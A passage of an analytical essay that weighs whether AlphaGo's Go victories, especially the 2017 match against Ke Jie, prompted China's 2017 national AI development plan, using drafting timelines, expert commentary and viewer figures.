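Much of the plan is a research agenda, from machine learning and chips to brain-inspired and quantum computing. It creates one large state project for AI and links it to existing research programmes, which the drafters called "1 + N". Universities are to open AI institutes and admit more doctoral students, schools are to teach AI and programming, and recruiters are to bring leading scientists from abroad. The plan lists uses of AI in farming, medicine, courts, policing and the armed forces. It also calls for laws, ethical norms and a system for assessing the safety of AI. The state is to provide money, though the plan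 gives no total, and companies are to lead commercial development.

Neither the translation nor the Chinese text of the plan mentions Go, AlphaGo or Google. Its closest reference is to "deep reinforcement learning", the family of methods behind AlphaGo, which is one of many research topics listed. The stated reasons for acting are competition with developed countries that have their own AI strategies, slower economic growth, an ageing population and China's weakness in basic theory and high-end chips. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), the vice minister of science and technology, Wang Zhigang, attributed the "new generation" of AI to the internet, big data, supercomputers and neuroscience.

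The plan doesn't mention AlphaGo, but that is only weak evidence that AlphaGo had no influence on it. China's cabinet would be unlikely to admit that an American company's board-game program had prompted national policy, especially when China blocks that company's main services.

Specialists who studied the plan when it came out explained it without citing AlphaGo as a cause. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) placed it in China's tradition of central planning. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, contrasted it with the American Moon programme, which had one clear aim, and compared it to "a Santa's list of desiderata". Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argued that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, had driven the plan in order to stay relevant. The plan does place its implementation office inside that ministry. If these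 specialists are right, ordinary rivalry between government departments explains much of the plan, and the comparison with Sputnik fits badly, because the American response to Sputnik is remembered for the single goal of reaching the Moon.

### When officials began drafting it

The State Council posted the plan on the government website on 20 July, but its notice is dated 8 July, so the plan was finished within 42 days of Ke's last game. That is very little time to write a plan that covers most of the economy and to get many departments to agree to it. Creemers thought that several passages were there only to placate people in the bureaucracy, which suggests lengthy negotiation.

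Officials had announced the plan more than ten weeks before Ke's first game. On 11 March 2017 the minister of science and technology, Wan Gang, told reporters that the government was drafting a national AI plan and setting up a special fund for basic research and core technologies. According to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017), he expected publication soon after the annual session of parliament, which was due to end four days later.

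Preparations for the plan had begun by 2016 at the latest. On 1 September that year, the Chinese Academy of Engineering held a meeting to found an expert committee for a project called "AI 2.0". Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) records that the science ministry had commissioned the academy to draw up a strategy for leadership in AI by 2030. The plan's best-known goal therefore existed in outline almost nine months before the match. The 2017 plan also covers the technologies that Chinese planners grouped as "AI 2.0", so it probably grew out of this work.

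An earlier programme, the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* of May 2016, had more modest aims. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the government promised to bring Chinese AI level with the rest of the world by 2018 and to create a market worth roughly hundreds of billions of yuan (the text gives only "the 100-billion level"). The programme promoted smart homes, driverless cars, security systems, wearable devices and robots. It carried out State Council guidelines issued in 2015, before AlphaGo had played Lee, and the 2017 plan lists it among the foundations China could build on.

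In early 2017, the state added AI to its list of large science projects running to 2030, and in February China's main economic planning agency said it would fund a national deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu. *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, a paper by a group of experts who worked on the plan, gives the plan's period as 2015–2030. The starting year may be a convention of Chinese planning rather than the year drafting began, so it is less useful evidence than the September 2016 meeting.

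The plan's delay could support the stronger claim, but no official or adviser has said that the match changed the plan or made it easier to approve. Wan had expected the plan in the spring, and it appeared in July, after Ke's loss in Wuzhen. Officials might have rewritten parts of it or won approval more easily because of the match, but large government plans are often late for ordinary reasons.

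The timing fits the Lee Sedol match much better. The May 2016 programme came out about ten weeks after that match, and the expert committee met less than six months after it. Lee's defeat came too late to explain the 2015 guidelines, but it could have helped turn a programme for consumer products and robots into a strategy for world leadership.

### What AlphaGo's victories changed

The best evidence that AlphaGo influenced the plan comes from two professors who had advised the government on AI. They spoke to The New York Times in July 2017, and the newspaper did not name them. According to Quartz, they thought the defeats of Chinese and South Korean players had "played a role" in the government's ambitions.

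Other accounts of the same interviews went further. In August, CNAS (2017), an American think tank, carried an article that said the professors believed the games had "galvanized the country's politicians" to invest. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), citing The New York Times, stated that the "Go debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment. The professors were well placed to know what officials had discussed, but because they were anonymous, it is hard to judge how close they were to the decision. They also spoke of AlphaGo's victories together and did not single out the match with Ke.

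Chinese business leaders were already citing AlphaGo as a reason for the state to do more about AI before that match. On 6 March 2017 Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi and a member of the national legislature, called for a national AI strategy. Liu (2017), in *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI*, quotes him as saying that AlphaGo's success had drawn the public's attention to AI and might drive a technological revolution. Lei had a commercial interest, since Xiaomi had decided the year before to build an AI laboratory. His speech did not start the drafting of the plan, because Wan announced five days later that it was under way.

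According to Lawfare, an American national security website, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) held high-level seminars on what AlphaGo's win over Lee meant for warfare, and the win appears to have "captured the PLA's imagination at the highest levels". The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) likewise dates the Sputnik moment to 2016 and adds that many of China's leading computer scientists attended the games in person.

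South Korea's government responded openly to a Go match. The World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes how Lee's defeat shocked the Korean public and how the science ministry then laid out an AI strategy in response to the attention. No Chinese official document draws such a connection. The Korean case makes it more plausible that a Go match could prompt a government to act, but it also shows what a direct response looks like, since the strategy came soon after the games and its makers acknowledged the reason.

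Some writers nevertheless credit the match with prompting the plan. The South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* described Ke's defeat as a moment that "spurred China into a concerted, state-directed effort to catch up". The same newspaper had reported in March 2017, two months before the match, that the government was drafting the plan.

Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in China, did much to popularize the phrase "Sputnik moment" for AlphaGo's effect on China. His book *AI Superpowers* (2018) opens with Ke slumped in his chair in Wuzhen and notes that the plan appeared less than two months after his last game, but it does not say that the match led to the plan. Lee traces China's "artificial-intelligence fever" to AlphaGo's earlier match in Seoul, and he concedes that the excitement did not quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik. He was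 describing the mood among entrepreneurs and engineers in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, which he could observe from his office. He did not have comparable insight into the State Council, and his fund stood to gain from enthusiasm about Chinese AI.

Most of the evidence that a match influenced officials concerns the 2016 match. Writers probably keep returning to Ke's match because it makes a better story, with a Chinese champion playing in China and a national plan following within two months.

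### Xi Jinping's reported reaction

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020) that China's engagement with AI began with Xi's "personal reaction to the defeat of the world's Go champion". By their account, Xi then declared that China had to lead in the technology and set the targets for 2020 and 2025 himself.

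Allison and Schmidt presented this as a summary of Lee's book but gave no page number. Lee's passage on the match and the plan does not support it. There he attributes the plan to "the Chinese central government" and does not mention Xi. Allison and Schmidt also cited congressional testimony by the researcher Jeffrey Ding, but only for the wording of the targets.

The essay is also inconsistent about when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It correctly gives 2016 in one place but later says 2017, when the opponent was Ke. The error is surprising, since Schmidt had watched Ke's first game from the hall in Wuzhen. The error also makes it unclear which defeat Xi is supposed to have reacted to.

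The project still probably had some support from the top of the government. The Fudan notice of September 2016 says that "the governor of China" had approved the idea behind the AI 2.0 meeting. That phrase is probably a clumsy translation of a term for a national leader. If so, the support came well before Ke played, but the notice does not name the leader or mention Go.

### How many people watched

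Lee writes that the five games in Seoul drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers. Google gave about 280 million as the total audience and 60 million as the number who watched online in China. Lee seems to have mistaken the total for the Chinese figure. If 280 million was the worldwide audience, the Chinese audience must have been smaller, because many Koreans also followed the match.

An audience of 280 million would be about one in five people in China, and 60 million about one in 23. The smaller number leaves out people who watched only on television, so the true figure may lie somewhere in between. Even 60 million is a huge audience for a board game, and enough to make AlphaGo well known among educated city dwellers.

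There is no comparable figure for Wuzhen, and the ban on live coverage weakens a literal comparison with Sputnik. Lee himself recounts that Americans followed the satellite across the night sky and tuned in to its radio signals, and that their anxiety put pressure on the government. The Chinese government would probably not have banned the broadcast if it had wanted to rally the country around Ke's defeat in the same way.

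Officials and engineers did not need the broadcast to follow the match, however. Specialists could study the moves, and the ministry had its own expert committee to explain what the program had achieved. A one-party state can adopt a technology policy without public alarm, so the ban does not rule out that the match influenced the people who made the decision. But AlphaGo had already beaten Lee and the professionals it met online, so experts could have learned little about the state of the technology from another win in Wuzhen.

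The plan directs officials to use traditional and new media to publicise progress in AI quickly and to build public consensus in favour of developing it. Weeks earlier, censors had kept AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, a famous demonstration of AI, off the air. The two policies are easier to reconcile if the plan's drafters had Chinese achievements in mind.

### Chinese Go programs and the plan's targets

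Chinese developers caught up quickly in Go itself. In January 2018, three months before Ke's loss to Golaxy, Tencent's program Fine Art beat him even though he had a two-stone head start. These results are weak evidence of the plan's effect, because it was less than a year old and DeepMind had published methods that a large company with enough computers could build on.

Investment also grew quickly. By March 2017, Chinese AI start-ups had raised $1.1 billion, compared with $8.1 billion in the United States, according to the South China Morning Post. Lee puts the Chinese share of all AI venture funding in 2017 at 48 per cent and treats this as a response to the plan. But the plan came out in the second half of that year, so investors must have made some of those commitments before it was published.

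Whether China has met the plan's goals depends partly on how one reads them. The State Council wanted "some technologies and applications" to lead the world by 2025, but it also said in the 2017 plan that China already led in speech and image recognition, so by that standard the goal was partly met when it was set. The targets in yuan are also hard to check, because the plan does not define the "core" AI industry and the total can change a great deal depending on which companies one includes. The central goal, to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, is not due until 2030.

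The government has also set goals for AI adoption. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) translates the "AI+" policy, which emphasizes getting almost every industry to use AI between 2025 and 2035 and supports open-source development. The Chinese text sets targets of over 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and over 90 per cent by 2030. Its 2027 goal for the core industry is rapid growth, with no figure in yuan.
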